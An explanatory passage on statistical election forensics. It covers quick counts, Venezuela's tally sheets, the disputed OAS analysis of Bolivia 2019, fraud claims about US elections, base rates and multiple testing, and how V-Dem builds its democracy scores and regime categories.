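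Some alterations could be honest corrections. VoxDev's *The impact of human error in vote tallies* found inconsistent numbers on more than two in five tally sheets in more recent Mexican elections, but no evidence that partisan fraud was the cause. Inconsistent numbers are not the same as visible alterations, but they show how many mistakes tired poll workers can make. Warner and colleagues used similar image analysis on forms from about 30,000 Kenyan polling stations in 2013, and note that scholars still have a poor understanding of how irregularities on such forms relate to systematic fraud. The link between the Mexican alterations and the opposition's absence makes fraud a better explanation than clumsiness for much of the pattern.

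### Quick counts

Observers can detect changes to the totals much sooner if they collect their own copies of the results. A quick count is a parallel vote tabulation that uses a random sample of polling stations instead of every station. Observers record the result at each sampled station as soon as officials finish counting, then use the sample to estimate the national or city-wide result.

The sample can be fairly small. If a candidate's share varies between stations with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the average of 269 similarly sized stations has a standard error of 10/√269, or about 0.6 points. The estimate should be within about 1.2 points of the true figure 95 percent of the time. This holds only if the sample is random. Observers also need to keep the list of stations secret, since officials who know it can count honestly at those stations and cheat elsewhere.

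In Russia's March 2012 presidential election, volunteers in St Petersburg had signed copies of the results from 269 stations, about 12 percent of the city's total, which FREE Policy Briefs describes as a nearly random sample. The copies implied that Putin had won 50 percent of the city's vote, but the official figure was 65 percent. Sampling error could not plausibly explain a gap of 15 points. The copies recorded what the stations had reported, so the gap also showed that the fraud had happened at the territorial commissions that added up the results. In Moscow, by contrast, independent counts of the same election nearly matched the official result.

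A quick count cannot detect ballots stuffed before the count, because the station's result already includes them. A risk-limiting audit checks the paper ballots themselves but has a similar weakness. In Vlasikha, both would have counted the replacement ballots.

### Venezuela's tally sheets, 2024

Each voting machine in Venezuela prints a tally sheet, and party witnesses are entitled to a copy. In the July 2024 presidential election, the opposition tried to collect the sheets from every machine and published about 25,000 of them, covering roughly 83 percent of the machines. The published sheets showed about 7.3 million votes, or 67 percent, for Edmundo González and about 3.3 million, or 30 percent, for Nicolás Maduro.

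The missing sheets were not a random sample, and Maduro may have done better where the opposition failed to get copies. But the votes on those sheets could not have made him the winner. If the missing machines recorded about as many votes each as the others, they held some 2.2 million, and Maduro would have had only about 5.5 million even if he had received all of them.

The missing sheets cannot explain the difference between the opposition's figures and the official ones either. With 80 percent of the votes counted, the electoral council credited González with 4.4 million, and about 2.5 million votes remained. He could therefore have finished with at most 7 million, fewer than he had on the published sheets alone, so one set of figures had to be false.

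Each sheet has a QR code that contains its results. The Associated Press read the codes on nearly 24,000 of the published sheets, from 79 percent of the voting machines, and counted 6.89 million votes for González and 3.13 million for Maduro. This confirms that the opposition had added up the sheets correctly, but it does not rule out forgery, since a forger could print matching codes.

But Kronick's argument implies that forged sheets would also have had to match the paper receipts. The council also had its own results from every machine. It could have exposed a forged sheet by publishing the real one, but it had still not done so in 2025.

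Maduro lost by more than two to one on the sheets, so clerical rounding, the innocent explanation for the council's suspicious totals, cannot account for the announced result.

The council could withhold its own records but not the copies that witnesses had already taken from the polling stations. Moscow's electronic voting lacks this protection because it produces no separate printed result at each polling station for a witness to take home.

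## False alarms and how to weigh a statistical warning

Venezuela's tally sheets supported the suspicions that the electoral council's round percentages raised. In Bolivia, five years earlier, a statistical warning helped bring down a president, and other researchers later found basic errors in the analysis behind it.

### Bolivia's late-counted votes

Evo Morales sought a fourth term as Bolivia's president on 20 October 2019. He needed a lead of ten percentage points to avoid a runoff. At 7:40 that evening, the electoral tribunal published preliminary results from about 84 percent of the tally sheets, which put him a little over seven points ahead of Carlos Mesa. It then published nothing new for almost 24 hours. When it resumed, with 95 percent of the sheets verified, Morales led by 10.14 points. His final lead was 10.57.

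The Organization of American States (OAS), which had sent 92 observers and experts, expressed "deep concern and surprise at the drastic and hard-to-explain change" (MercoPress, 2019). Three weeks after the vote, the OAS released a preliminary audit that repeated the concern, and Morales agreed to a new election. Within hours, the heads of the army and the police asked him to resign, and he fled to Mexico. Security forces killed twenty of his supporters within a week. Many Bolivians' existing objections to his candidacy also contributed to the crisis. Voters had refused to relax the presidential term limit in a 2016 referendum, but a court had then removed it.

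Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez (2022), in *Do shifts in late-counted votes signal fraud?*, argue that an honest count would also have moved towards Morales. Bolivia chooses poll workers at random from the voters registered at each booth, so booths with less-educated voters also have less-educated poll workers, who take slightly longer to finish the count. Less-educated voters tended to favour Morales. Even short delays mattered, because about 97 percent of the tally sheets arrived between 4:30 and 9:00 p.m. At the busiest time, an extra ten minutes moved a booth from the 36th to the 46th percentile of the reporting order. Morales's average lead rose from near zero to about 40 points over the evening, but the rise was much less steep after the researchers accounted for education, region and how rural each area was.

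The count could also jump without fraud. Staff picked each tally sheet to verify at random from those that had arrived, so whenever they fell behind, early and late sheets got mixed together. Suppose there are 100 sheets and Morales's share rises by half a point from each sheet to the next, from 10 percent on the first to 59.5 percent on the last. If staff verify the first 50 in order and the rest at random, his share will jump from 34.5 percent on the 50th sheet to an average of about 47 percent on the 51st.

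The OAS's final audit claimed that Morales's share jumped when staff had verified 95 percent of the preliminary count. Its analysts had smoothed the data with a kind of running average, which is unreliable at a cutoff because it has data on only one side. If his share rose steadily by one point for every percent of the vote counted, and the average covered four percent of the count, it would be two points too low just before the cutoff and two points too high just after it. The graph would then show a four-point jump that never happened. When Idrobo and colleagues fitted sloping lines instead, the visible jump disappeared. They estimated a jump of 2.7 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −4.4 to 7.3, so the data are consistent with no jump.

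A second OAS graph, based on the slower official count, showed Morales's share climbing steeply at the end. The analysts had sorted the times alphabetically, which put 7:01 p.m. straight after 7:01 a.m. The climb disappears when the times are sorted chronologically.

Other researchers still argued that there was fraud. Escobari and Hoover (2020), in *Evo Morales and Electoral Fraud in Bolivia*, treated the interruption as a natural experiment and found a statistically significant gain for Morales. An earlier version compared booths in the same precinct before and after publication stopped, and Idrobo and colleagues reply that this comparison ignored the trend already under way. Bolivia assigns voters to booths by surname. Surnames are linked to ethnicity, which is linked to education and support for Morales, so even neighbouring booths can differ in how quickly they report and how they vote.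 Mebane (2019) used eforensics and estimated that there were fraudulent votes, but too few to decide the result.

### The evidence in Bolivia that was not statistical

The OAS stood by its conclusion, and much of its case did not depend on the trend. According to its *General Elections 2019 and 2020, Plurinational State of Bolivia, Final Report*, the tribunal gave inconsistent reasons for stopping the preliminary count. At 10:40 p.m., the tribunal's president said auditors had detected an unknown server. Five hours later, its members said they had stopped because they had reached their target of 80 percent. When the count resumed, more than 1,400 tally sheets went through a second server, which neither the tribunal's technical staff nor its auditors controlled.

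These serious failures show that someone could have changed the results, but not that anyone did. CEPR, a research organisation critical of the OAS, points out that the auditing company investigated the server behind the first alert and found no altered data. That finding doesn't establish what happened on the second server.

The OAS also identified 226 tally sheets filled out by people who had each completed two or more at the same voting centre. CEPR's *Preliminary Analysis of the Findings of the Final Report* notes that the OAS alleged forged signatures in only one of these cases and that most of the centres were very small. The handwriting has a plausible innocent explanation, because OAS observers had found that most poll workers were poorly trained and kept asking officials for help. Still, the 226 sheets were about 0.65 percent of the total. If they were of average size and every vote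 on them was for Morales, discarding them would have cut his lead from 10.57 points to just under ten. On those assumptions, the result depended on whether the sheets were genuine, which the handwriting alone can't establish.

The quick counts were a better reason for concern than the supposed jump, and may have been the OAS's strongest statistical evidence. The OAS's own count gave Morales a lead of 3.5 points, and two by Bolivian organisations gave him 4.5 and 5.5. The value of these figures depends on how complete and representative the samples were. A quick count does not depend on the order of reporting if observers wait for every station in a random sample, but if they publish before the slow stations report, it has the same bias as the early official results.

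### Claims about the 2020 American election

After Donald Trump lost the 2020 presidential election, his supporters circulated many statistical arguments that the result was impossible. Eggers, Garro and Grimmer (2021) examined the most prominent ones in *No evidence for systematic voter fraud* and found that each supposed anomaly either had not occurred or was normal.

The most extreme figure came from a lawsuit against Pennsylvania, which claimed that Joe Biden had less than a one in a quadrillion chance of winning honestly. Its expert, Charles Cicchetti, tested whether Biden's expected number of votes in a state equaled Hillary Clinton's in 2016. In Arizona, Clinton won 44.6 percent of 2.41 million votes and Biden won 49.4 percent of 3.33 million. The difference is about 570,000 votes, or 477 standard deviations if every voter behaves like an independent coin toss. This shows only that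 more people voted in 2020 and that a larger share of them preferred the Democrat. When Eggers and colleagues applied the same test to state results since 1960, it rejected the hypothesis of equal expected votes in 1,488 of 1,498 cases.

Another argument used a graph of Michigan precincts. Voters there can tick one box for all of a party's candidates or choose candidates separately. For each precinct, Shiva Ayyadurai plotted Trump's share among the one-box voters on the horizontal axis and his share among the other voters minus his one-box share on the vertical axis. The points sloped downwards, which Ayyadurai took as a sign that machines had switched votes to Biden.

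An honest election would produce the same slope. Both shares are imperfect measures of Trump's local support, so where one is unusually high, the other will usually be closer to average. If he won 80 percent of one-box voters and 72 percent of the others in one precinct, its point would be at −8. If he won 20 percent and 28 percent in another, its point would be at +8. Eggers and colleagues found the same pattern in Alabama's 2008 election, where nobody suspected fraud. It was statistically significant in 29 of the 35 counties they examined.

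The order of counting misled people in 2020 too. Pennsylvania starts processing postal ballots, which lean Democratic, only on election day, so Biden did not overtake Trump there until 61 hours after the polls closed. North Carolina counts postal ballots in advance, and Biden led there early but lost.

Audits supported the official results. Dolan (2025), in *New research shows 2020 U.S. vote counts were extraordinarily accurate*, describes a study of audits in 856 jurisdictions across 27 states. The average error was a few thousandths of a percent, and the errors did not systematically favour either candidate. These audits can't detect every kind of fraud, but they should have revealed large-scale vote switching by machines wherever officials compared the totals with paper ballots.

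### The "Russian tail" in 2024

Four years later, Trump's opponents made similar claims. The Election Truth Alliance, a nonprofit founded after his 2024 victory, first analysed Clark County, Nevada. Its *Analysis of 2024 Election Results in Clark County Indicates Manipulation* (2025) compared the patterns there with those in Russia and Georgia. One supposed sign of manipulation was that the candidates' shares varied less between voting machines in early voting than on election day.

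A psychologist posting on the forum Metabunk, in *Claim*, identified a simpler cause: larger samples vary less. If two candidates are tied, chance gives each candidate's vote share a standard deviation of 5 percentage points on a machine with 100 ballots, but only 1.6 points on one with 1,000. The Nevada Independent's *Analysis undermines claims that GOP switched votes to Trump in Nevada* attributes the trends to the partisan make-up of the precincts.

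In Pennsylvania, the alliance used Shpilkin's method and found a "Russian tail", in which Trump's share rose with turnout. But registered Republicans turned out at higher rates than registered Democrats in nearly every county, which can produce a tail without a single false vote. Suppose that 80 percent of Republicans and 65 percent of Democrats vote, and that everyone votes for their own party:

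| Precinct | Registered Republicans | Registered Democrats | Turnout | Republican votes | Democratic votes | Republican share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 700 | 69.5% | 240 | 455 | 35% |
| B | 700 | 300 | 75.5% | 560 | 195 | 74% |

If an analyst treated precinct A as the honest core, Shpilkin's method would give an expected count of 240/455 × 195, or about 103, Republican votes in precinct B. The other 457 would count as excess, although all of them are real.

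The alliance found a similar pattern in Wayne County, Michigan, outside Detroit. According to Daily Press' *Disputed data, familiar claims* (2026), a township clerk in the county, which has many Arab American voters, attributed weak Democratic turnout to anger over Gaza. Justin Grimmer, who worked on the 2020 claims, said people had produced almost the same heat map of the county in 2020 to allege fraud in the other direction.

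Pennsylvania carried out both risk-limiting audits and smaller spot checks in 2024, and its chief election official was an appointee of the losing party. Audit quality varies between states, though. Free Speech For People (2025), an advocacy group, reviewed seven swing states and criticised Michigan for auditing months after the election, when officials have certified the computerised totals. A late audit can still find an error, but it is less useful for stopping the wrong person from taking office.

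The alliance agrees that statistics can't prove fraud and has asked for hand counts. Hand counts are a reasonable way to settle the question, but strong Republican turnout would produce the same pattern, so the pattern gives little reason to expect that a hand count would find fraud.

### Calculating the chance of fraud

Kirill Kalinin, who studies elections in authoritarian countries, told Walker and Huseman that methods like eforensics work "well on autocracies. I'm not so sure about democracies." One reason to expect this is that the same warning is more likely to be a false alarm where fraud is rare.

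Suppose that 5 percent of elections are falsified, and that a test catches 80 percent of those but also flags 5 percent of honest elections. Out of 1,000 elections, 50 are falsified and the test flags 40 of them. It also flags 47.5 of the 950 honest ones, on average. Only 40 of the 87.5 flags are correct, so a flagged election has about a 46 percent chance of being falsified. This is an application of Bayes's rule:

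P(fraud | flag) = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

Here b is the base rate, meaning the share of elections that are falsified, s is the share of falsified elections that the test catches, and f is the share of honest elections that it flags. The next table keeps s at 80 percent and varies the other two:

| Base rate of fraud | Chance of fraud after a flag, if f = 5% | Chance of fraud after a flag, if f = 30% |
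|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 3% |
| 5% | 46% | 12% |
| 20% | 80% | 40% |
| 50% | 94% | 73% |

In practice, nobody knows these numbers well. The base rate depends on what counts as a falsified election and which countries are similar enough to compare. The false-alarm rate can also be far higher than the analyst intended, as it was for second-digit tests.

A second test can help a lot if it is independent of the first. In the original example, a flag from another equally accurate test would raise the chance of fraud from 46 to 93 percent. The Election Truth Alliance said it ran several tests to avoid relying too much on any one. But Shpilkin's method and eforensics both respond to high turnout combined with strong support for the winner, so enthusiastic Republicans could set off both.

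### The problem of running many tests

An analyst who runs 20 independent tests on an honest election, each with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, has a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one false alarm. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable rate by the number of tests. Each test then uses a threshold of 0.25 percent, and the chance of any false alarm falls to about 5 percent. But the analyst also misses more fraud, because a typical test that would have caught a given fraud 80 percent of the time catches it only about 41 percent of the time at the stricter threshold.

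The correction works only if the analyst counts every test, including those that gave no significant result. Many tests are easy to overlook because they consist of choices about which data to use or how to group them. One anonymous analysis claimed that Biden had done 5.6 percent better than expected in counties with voting machines made by Dominion or Hart. Eggers and colleagues concluded that this result came partly from p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. After accounting for the 2016 vote, they found that Biden did 0.2 points worse in Dominion counties, a difference well within the margin of error.

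Analysts can limit this freedom by choosing their tests, data and thresholds before they see the returns. The OAS's final report called its 95 percent cutoff "an arbitrary point", and the cutoff matched neither when publication stopped nor when verification paused for the night. Idrobo and colleagues recommend that observers decide in advance when they will use statistical evidence, rely on established indicators and have someone review the work. They also suggest releasing the data and code with the findings. David Rosnick noticed the alphabetical sorting only after the OAS had posted its files, by which time Morales had long since left office.

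It also helps to run the chosen test on past elections that people trust. By doing this, Cicchetti could have quickly learned that his test rejected almost everything.

### Wrong accusations and convenient denials

A false alarm can do damage even when it does not change who governs. In a December 2020 survey that Eggers and colleagues cite, more than 75 percent of Republican voters saw merit in claims that, for example, millions of ballots were fraudulent or voting machines were manipulated. Some state lawmakers then moved to change access to voting in the name of preventing fraud.

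Corrections usually reach fewer people than the original claim. In a 2025 working paper on Pennsylvania, Mebane estimated that the number of potentially fraudulent votes exceeded Trump's winning margin, but acknowledged that most of them might be false positives. The Election Truth Alliance publicised the estimate and cited it in a lawsuit. Walker and Huseman report that the paper's first version singled out Philadelphia and Huntingdon counties, and that a revised version replaced Huntingdon with Bradford without explanation. The first version was still on Mebane's website in September 2026.

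Waiting for certainty is also risky, because a candidate who stole an election may be in office before the analysts finish. Observers can reduce both risks by asking for specific records instead of announcing that a trend is inexplicable. In Bolivia, the OAS could have demanded the remaining tally sheets and an explanation for the interruption without suggesting that the late votes were suspect.

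Governments that cheat can also exploit past false alarms by dismissing a sound finding as another. But general doubts about statistics are not a good answer to a specific result. The excess of round percentages in Russia, for example, was absent in Spain, Poland and Germany. A government with an innocent explanation should be able to state it and show that it produces the same pattern elsewhere.

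A government accused of fraud can also publish its detailed results. If honest governments withheld them in 10 percent of disputes and dishonest ones in 80 percent, a refusal would multiply the odds of fraud by eight. Venezuela's electoral council refused to publish them. Bolivia's results were available for every booth, so outsiders could check the OAS's work.

However, missing records are not always the government's fault. During the unrest in Bolivia, fires destroyed electoral offices in three of the nine departments. After Bolivia's attorney general commissioned a study of the election's computer systems, the OAS responded that no one could ever definitively confirm the outcome, according to Caribbean News Global's *OAS General Secretariat reiterates the findings of the Electoral Integrity Analysis*. This claim is much weaker than an allegation of fraud and fits the evidence better.

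## How V-Dem turns expert answers into scores and regime categories

V-Dem can assess an election even when the authorities publish no precinct returns, because it relies mainly on people who study the country. Research assistants collect facts, such as election dates. For questions that call for judgment, V-Dem looks for at least five experts on each country and topic. According to *V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026), most of these experts are academics, at least three of the five should be citizens or permanent residents of the country, and V-Dem turns away people with close ties to a party or to senior officials. It keeps the experts' names secret for their safety and because some governments have an incentive to influence their own ratings.

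Each expert independently fills in an online survey on a subject they know, such as elections or the courts, and rates their confidence in every answer.

### One question and five answers

One question in the elections survey asks whether an election was free of violence by people other than the government and its agents. There are five possible answers:

| Score | Answer | Approximate meaning |
|---|---|---|
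| 0 | No | Widespread violence, with many people killed or displaced |
| 1 | Not really | Significant violence in limited areas, perhaps with a few deaths |
| 2 | Somewhat | Limited outbursts for a day or two in a small part of the country |
| 3 | Almost | A few isolated acts, with no deaths and very few injuries |
| 4 | Peaceful | No election violence between civilians |

Experts can still interpret these descriptions differently. If a fight between party supporters injures a dozen people, one expert may answer "almost" and another "somewhat". They agree about what happened, but a simple average would treat their answers as a disagreement about the facts.

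V-Dem deals with this by using an item response model, as *The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026) explains. Item response models are best known from educational testing, where they estimate students' ability from answers to questions of varying difficulty. In V-Dem's version, the election takes the place of the student and the experts take the place of the test questions.

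The model assumes that each election has a true level of peacefulness, z, on a continuous scale where 0 is about average. An expert perceives z with some random error, then picks the answer that fits the perceived level. Experts differ in their thresholds, which are the points where they switch from one answer to the next, and in σ, the typical size of their errors. If an expert uses a certain answer for levels between a and b, the probability of that answer is:

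P(answer) = Φ((b − z)/σ) − Φ((a − z)/σ)

Φ(x) is the probability that a random draw from a standard normal curve is below x. For example, suppose an election has z = 0.6 and an expert answers "almost" for levels between 0.2 and 1.2. If the expert's σ is 0.5, the probability of that answer is Φ(1.2) − Φ(−0.8), or 67 percent. If σ is 2, the probability is 20 percent, because large errors often lead the expert to choose another category.

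V-Dem has to work in the other direction, from the answers to z. Here is an invented example with five experts whose thresholds and typical errors we already know:

| Expert | Answer | Levels for which the expert gives this answer | Typical error (σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.2 to 1.2 | 0.5 |
| B | 2 | −0.3 to 0.8 | 0.5 |
| C | 3 | 0.4 to 1.4 | 0.5 |
| D | 3 | 0.3 to 1.3 | 0.5 |
| E | 1 | −1.5 to −0.5 | 2 |

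The average answer is 2.4, but any level between 0.4 and 0.8 would explain the answers of A, B, C and D without any errors. Expert B saw the same election as the others but has stricter standards.

Suppose we expect z to be near 0, with a standard deviation of 1, before seeing the answers. The five answers then give a best estimate of 0.58. Expert E's answer lowers the estimate by only 0.03 because E often makes large errors. If E were as reliable as the others, the estimate would be 0.29.

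### How the model learns each expert's standards

Nobody knows the thresholds and errors in advance, so the model estimates them together with the scores, using the same kind of repeated random draws as eforensics. V-Dem publishes the median draw as the score, along with an uncertainty interval that contains 68 percent of the draws.

If expert B keeps giving lower answers than other experts on the same country, the model estimates that B is strict. If expert E's answers don't track the other experts' answers, it estimates that E is unreliable. Comparisons between countries are harder because most experts rate only one country. If all the experts on Norway were strict and all those on Peru were lenient, the experts within each group would still agree with one another, and their answers wouldn't show that the two groups had used different standards.

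V-Dem therefore asks some experts to rate a second country over a long period, and about one in eight have done so. It also uses anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented cases that name no country or year. A vignette for the violence question might read: "Supporters of two parties fight in a provincial town on the eve of the election. Police restore order by morning, and eleven people need hospital treatment." An expert on Norway and an expert on Peru can both rate this. If one answers "somewhat" and the other "almost", they probably have different standards, since they have the same information.

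V-Dem writes vignettes to fall near the border between two answers, where they reveal the most about an expert's thresholds. Rating them is optional, and experts who agree usually get a random selection covering about a fifth of their questions. After each round, V-Dem replaces some of the vignettes that experts ordered inconsistently.

Even so, the links between countries are sparse, so the model's starting assumption matters. Pemstein and colleagues show this with ratings of political killings in the Netherlands. When the model started by assuming that every country was average, it pulled Dutch scores towards the middle. The estimate even fell in 2013–2014, the only period in which all the experts agreed that there were no political killings. V-Dem now starts from the experts' average answer, weighted by their confidence, and lets the model adjust it. This removes the false drop, but where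 links to other countries are missing, the score remains close to a simple average.

### What the uncertainty interval leaves out

The interval reflects disagreement between experts and the estimated size of their random errors, but not mistakes they all share. Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge that the model largely assumes that experts have no biases other than differences in thresholds. If all five experts rely on newspapers that failed to report violence in a remote province, they may agree on "peaceful", and the model will treat their agreement as a sign of accuracy. The vignettes can't correct this error, because they test how experts judge a given set of facts, not whether they know the facts about a country. Researchers also disagree about whether experts as a group have become too pessimistic.

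The opposite problem arises when a lone dissenter is right. In the invented example, E could be the only expert who had heard about the violence, but the model would give E little weight if E's earlier answers had also differed from the others'. Since the 2023 edition, V-Dem has also checked whether each expert's new ratings differ from what the model would predict from that expert's past ratings and other experts' current ones. This is a sensible way to find careless or dishonest answers, but it could also cast suspicion on the first expert to notice a real change.

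To avoid overstating experts' reliability, V-Dem's model treats a period in which no expert changes a rating as a single observation. If it counted each year separately, five experts who gave Sweden the top score every year for 70 years would look extraordinarily reliable.

V-Dem treats a difference between two scores as real, rather than measurement error, if their 68 percent uncertainty intervals do not overlap. If two countries were really equal and their scores had independent errors of the same size, the intervals would still fail to overlap about 16 percent of the time. The conventional false alarm rate for a statistical test is 5 percent. The comparison is more reliable when the same experts rate one country in two different years, because some of their errors cancel out.

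A score can also change when the group of experts changes. In its codebook for the 2025 dataset, V-Dem strongly advises against using scores based on three or fewer ratings, because experts leaving has sometimes shifted scores significantly when nothing in the country had changed. The codebook also lists the election-violence question among about thirty measures for which the model's computation had not properly converged. For 2026, Pemstein and colleagues changed one of the model's starting assumptions to make convergence problems less common.

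### The Electoral Democracy Index

The violence question is one of eight in V-Dem's clean elections index. Others cover vote buying, intimidation by the government, the voter register, the independence of the election authority and irregularities such as ballot stuffing. V-Dem combines the eight measures into one score between 0 and 1 using factor analysis, which estimates a common quality behind several measures. It repeats the calculation with hundreds of draws from the model so that the index reflects uncertainty about the answers.

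Clean elections is one of five components of the Electoral Democracy Index (EDI), which also runs from 0 to 1. The others are elected officials, suffrage, freedom of association, and freedom of expression and alternative sources of information. The expression component includes questions about censorship, media bias, and the freedom of academics and artists (V-Dem 2025). The elected officials component depends more on formal rules, such as whether voters directly elect the head of government and who appoints the cabinet (V-Dem 2026).

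Coppedge and colleagues give the formula. With O for elected officials, S for suffrage, C for clean elections, A for association and X for expression, it is:

EDI = ½ × (O × S × C × A × X) + ½ × (O/8 + S/8 + C/4 + A/4 + X/4)

The first half multiplies the components, so a low score on any of them lowers the whole product. This reflects the view that the right to vote means little if the opposition cannot run. The second half is a weighted sum, in which a high score on one component can make up for a low score on another. Coppedge and colleagues compare Switzerland before 1971, which restricted the vote but let people organise and protest, with Italy under Mussolini, which did not allow people to do either. They saw no strong reason to prefer multiplying or adding, so they gave the two halves equal weight. In the sum, elected officials and suffrage count for half as much as the other components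 because a country can score well on them just by having the right formal institutions.

The formula means that a country can become much less democratic without any change in how it votes or counts. Consider a country that scores 1 on elected officials and suffrage, 0.9 on clean elections and 0.8 on association. The table shows two possible scores for expression:

| | Expression = 0.5 | Expression = 0.3 |
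|---|---|---|
| Product of the five components | 0.36 | 0.216 |
| Weighted sum | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| EDI | 0.58 | 0.48 |

V-Dem's usual minimum for an electoral democracy is 0.5. This country would fall below it once its expression score dropped to about 0.33, even if its elections stayed as clean as before. If the government left expression at 0.5 and rigged elections instead, the clean elections score would have to fall from 0.9 to about 0.65 to have the same effect.

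Coppedge and colleagues report that the official formula correlates at 0.94 to 0.99 with several alternatives, including pure multiplication and pure addition, so countries rank in nearly the same order whichever formula V-Dem uses. But the choice of formula can change which side of a fixed cutoff a country falls on. With expression at 0.3, the country in the example would score 0.75 by addition and 0.22 by multiplication.

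### Four categories and their borders

The Regimes of the World scheme sorts countries into four categories using the EDI and the scores on some individual expert questions. V-Dem converts these question scores back to their original scale of 0 to 4. For example, if the model gives a 90 percent chance that a typical expert would answer 4 and a 10 percent chance of 3, the converted score is 3.9.

| Category | Requirements |
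|---|---|
| Closed autocracy | No multiparty elections for the chief executive or the legislature |
| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections, but the country fails at least one requirement for electoral democracy |
| Electoral democracy | An EDI above 0.5, and scores above 2 on whether elections were free and fair and whether they were multiparty in practice |
| Liberal democracy | All of the above, plus a score above 0.8 for checks on the executive and civil liberties, and scores above 3 on access to justice for men, access to justice for women, and transparent and predictable law enforcement |

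A country has to meet every requirement for its category. A country with an EDI of 0.6 is still an electoral autocracy if experts rate its elections 1.9 for being free and fair. The censored country in the example, with an EDI of 0.48, is an electoral autocracy even if its votes were counted perfectly.

A cutoff can also put two nearly identical countries in different categories. A country with an EDI of 0.51 may be an electoral democracy while one with 0.49 is an electoral autocracy, although the difference is well within the margin of error. V-Dem therefore publishes a second version of the classification that marks borderline cases. *Variable*, a data guide from the Quality of Government (QoG) Institute, explains that this version has upper and lower bounds within the categories. For example, a closed autocracy is in the upper bound if the uncertainty intervals for its multiparty election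 scores reach the level of an electoral autocracy. In V-Dem's tables, a plus sign marks a country that could belong to the next category up, and a minus sign marks one that could belong to the next category down.

V-Dem's steering committee endorses its main democracy indices but has not officially endorsed these categories, although they supply many of the project's best-known headlines.

### The 2026 results

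Nord and colleagues count 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025:

| Category | Countries | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| Closed autocracy | 35 | 28% |
| Electoral autocracy | 57 | 46% |
| Electoral democracy | 56 | 19% |
| Liberal democracy | 31 | 7% |

The autocracies' lead of five is smaller than the uncertainty in the classifications. Thirteen of the democracies, including Kenya, Nigeria and Malaysia, could be autocracies, and eight of the autocracies, including Mexico and Indonesia, could be democracies. The number of democracies could therefore be anywhere from 74 to 95. The ends of this range are unlikely, because every borderline country on one side would have to be misclassified and none on the other. The true number could also fall outside the range, since a 68 percent interval will sometimes miss the true score of a country that doesn't look borderline.

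The population figures depend heavily on a few large countries. India, with almost 1.5 billion people, is an electoral autocracy in V-Dem's table and not a borderline case. If V-Dem had classified it as a democracy, the share of people living in autocracies would have been about 56 percent instead of 74. Large countries also affect averages that are weighted by population. The average level of liberal democracy has fallen by 10 percent from its 2012 peak and is back to its 1995 level if each country counts equally. Weighted by population, it has fallen by 30 percent from its 2003 peak and is back to its 1978 level.

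In 2025, the United States went from liberal to electoral democracy, and Bangladesh went from electoral to closed autocracy. An unelected interim government had run Bangladesh since an uprising in August 2024, which may explain the change, because closed autocracy depends on whether a country holds multiparty elections, not on how harshly it is governed. Mexico had become an electoral autocracy in 2024, after its governing party had spent years gaining control of more institutions.

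V-Dem also tracks changes that do not move a country into a different regime category. It counts small yearly movements in the EDI as an episode of change once they add up to more than 0.1. By this measure, 44 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2025 and 18 more democratic. The number becoming more autocratic has fallen from 50 in 2021, partly because Russia and Turkey settled into stable autocracy and dropped off the list.

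These numbers can change later because V-Dem recalculates the whole dataset every year as new ratings come in. According to V-Dem's *Download the data*, comparing index values from different versions can be misleading. To find out whether a country has declined, a reader should compare two years in the latest version, not the scores V-Dem published at the time.

### The United States

The United States had been a liberal democracy in V-Dem's data for more than 50 years. Nord and colleagues attribute its decline in 2025 mainly to the concentration of power in the presidency. The score for how well the legislature constrains the executive fell by a third in one year, to its lowest level in over a century. Scores for civil rights and freedom of expression fell to their lowest levels in 60 years. Since 2000, V-Dem has recorded only six one-year drops in its Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) larger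 than the US drop in 2025, five of them after military coups.

The LDI combines the EDI with a liberal component, L, which is the average of three scores: legislative constraints, judicial constraints, and equality before the law and individual liberty. The formula is:

LDI = 0.25 × EDI^1.585 + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × EDI^1.585 × L

The exponent makes the LDI exactly 0.5 for a country with an EDI of 0.5 and a perfect liberal component (L). A country's LDI can fall without any change in its elections. If a hypothetical country's EDI stays at 0.85 while L falls from 0.95 to 0.70, its LDI drops from 0.80 to 0.64, and it can no longer be classified as a liberal democracy because L is below 0.8.

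Nord and colleagues say that the electoral parts of American democracy remained stable in 2025. This offers limited reassurance, because experts rate most aspects of an election only when one takes place, and the United States held no national election that year. The midterm elections of November 2026 came too late for this edition.

The Electoral Democracy Index (EDI) also fell. V-Dem lists the United States among the countries becoming more autocratic, which requires a total fall of more than 0.1 in the EDI. Freedom of expression, one of the index's five components, was among the aspects that declined most. If the other four components were at 1, a fall of 0.16 in freedom of expression would lower the EDI by 0.1. The scores for the elections themselves were stable.

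The United States has a plus sign in V-Dem's table, which means it could still be a liberal democracy, though the headline about its lost status omits this. The evidence for the decline is much stronger than the evidence for the new category, because the decline appears in several separate scores and was far larger than most yearly changes.

### Hungary

Hungary is a useful test of the label "electoral autocracy" because its opposition parties run for office and its elections are real contests. It was a liberal democracy when Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, returned to power in 2010. Orbán's government gradually removed checks on its power, lowered the quality of elections and restricted the press. Hungary's LDI has fallen by 0.451 since 2009, the largest fall in V-Dem's main group of current autocratizers. V-Dem has classed it as an electoral autocracy since 2018, and its 2025 score is not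 borderline.

Hungarians voted again in April 2026, after the period that V-Dem's data cover. The winner of such an election does not settle whether the country is a democracy or an autocracy, because V-Dem's label describes the conditions under which parties compete. Levitsky and Way's definition of competitive authoritarianism explicitly allows for occasional opposition victories, and governments in full democracies often win re-election.

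A single election result is usually weak evidence of whether a country is an electoral autocracy. As a rough illustration with invented percentages, suppose that the opposition wins 20 percent of elections in electoral autocracies and 50 percent in democracies, and that we are initially 90 percent sure that a country is an electoral autocracy. An opposition victory would lower our confidence to 78 percent, and a government victory would raise it to 94 percent. The result would change our conclusion only if opposition victories were extremely rare in electoral autocracies or if we were unsure of the label to begin with.

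An opposition victory followed by a peaceful handover is good evidence that officials counted the votes honestly and that elected office still carried real power. It is much weaker evidence that state media treated the parties equally or that the government kept public money out of its campaign, because a popular enough opposition can win despite those disadvantages.

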